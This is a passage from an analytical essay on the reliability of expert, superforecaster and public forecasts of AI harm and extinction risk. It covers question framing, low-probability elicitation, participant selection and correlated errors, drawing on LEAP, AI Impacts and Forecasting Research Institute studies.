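Very small probabilities are hard to express on a percentage scale. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely might write 1% or 5% and mean much the same as one in a million. Examples of rare events give a sense of scale, but they could also pull answers towards the probabilities of those events, so the lower estimates people give after seeing them aren't necessarily more accurate. Ezra Karger, who works on LEAP, told 80,000 Hours in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that "we don't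 know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

The harm question leaves much less room for this kind of error. Halving an estimate of 62% gives 31%, whereas a person can lower an estimate of 1% by a factor of a thousand and still feel that she is saying "very unlikely". In a reply to Bouchard, one of LEAP's authors similarly described the extinction result as a problem of measuring low probabilities, and said that LEAP was testing how far the framing of its questions affected the answers.

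Wording still affects estimates in the middle of the scale. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on how the survey asked. If different wording moved LEAP's 62% by 10 percentage points in either direction, the estimate for 2035 would be between 26% and 36%.

People also tend to answer "50%" when they mean they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in 1999. This would pull the experts' 62% down and the public's 35% up, so the real difference between the groups may be larger than it looks. The public is more likely to do this than superforecasters, who have years of practice in avoiding it.

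The forecast dates are probably less reliable than the probability for 2050. Bouchard cites an AI Impacts survey in which the median date for human-level AI moved by 69 years when the question asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks". AI Impacts has also found that people's answers imply later dates when they are asked for the probability of an event by a given year than when they are asked for the year in which it reaches a given probability. LEAP normally asks for the year. If it had asked for the probability of a major harm event by 2035, the answer might well have been below 31%.

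### Who answers

The choice of participants can change an estimate even more than the format. In spring 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and described the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. After eight weeks of reading and discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20% among the worried participants and 0.12% among the sceptics.

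The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap between the two groups isn't representative. But two surveys that each recruited from only one side would have produced estimates that differed by a factor of more than 150. The worried group started at 25% and the sceptics at 0.10%. Discussion hardly narrowed the gap, even though the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant spent 31.

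Experts do not always agree either. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) finds that the AI experts who know least about AI safety are the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to study it. In either case, a panel's median forecast depends on how many safety specialists it includes.

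Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection inflates risk estimates generally, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. LEAP's weighting deals with part of this. If opinions on the harm question were as divided as on the Millennium Prize question, about 40% of the experts put the chance of harm below 50%. Adding one such sceptic for every five panelists would lower the median to 50%. A shift of that size is possible because most of the people LEAP listed never joined, but lowering the median to the public's 35% would take many more sceptics.

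Careless answers may not fully explain the public's lower estimate. Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast badly, and neither group systematically expected faster AI progress than the other. They didn't test forecasts of harm, so the accurate forecasters could still have given a higher probability of harm than the rest.

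Experts and superforecasters were recruited to the panel in different ways, and both groups put the chance by 2050 above 60%. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked from separate evidence, because they read the same news, see the same background material in the survey and can look up the results of earlier waves. In the 2023 project, one of the things most likely to change participants' minds about AI risk was whether their peers changed theirs.

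Averaging many forecasts cancels out individual errors but not shared ones. If each panelist's error is typically 20 percentage points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of a very large panel is still off by about 14 points (20 × √0.5), the same as the average of two people whose errors are unrelated. The correlation appears substantial in the tournament, because experts and superforecasters were both too low on all four AI results and too high on both climate technologies. Forecasts from people with different information, such as grid engineers, hospital managers and insurers, would probably improve the estimate more than another hundred forecasts from the professions already on the panel.
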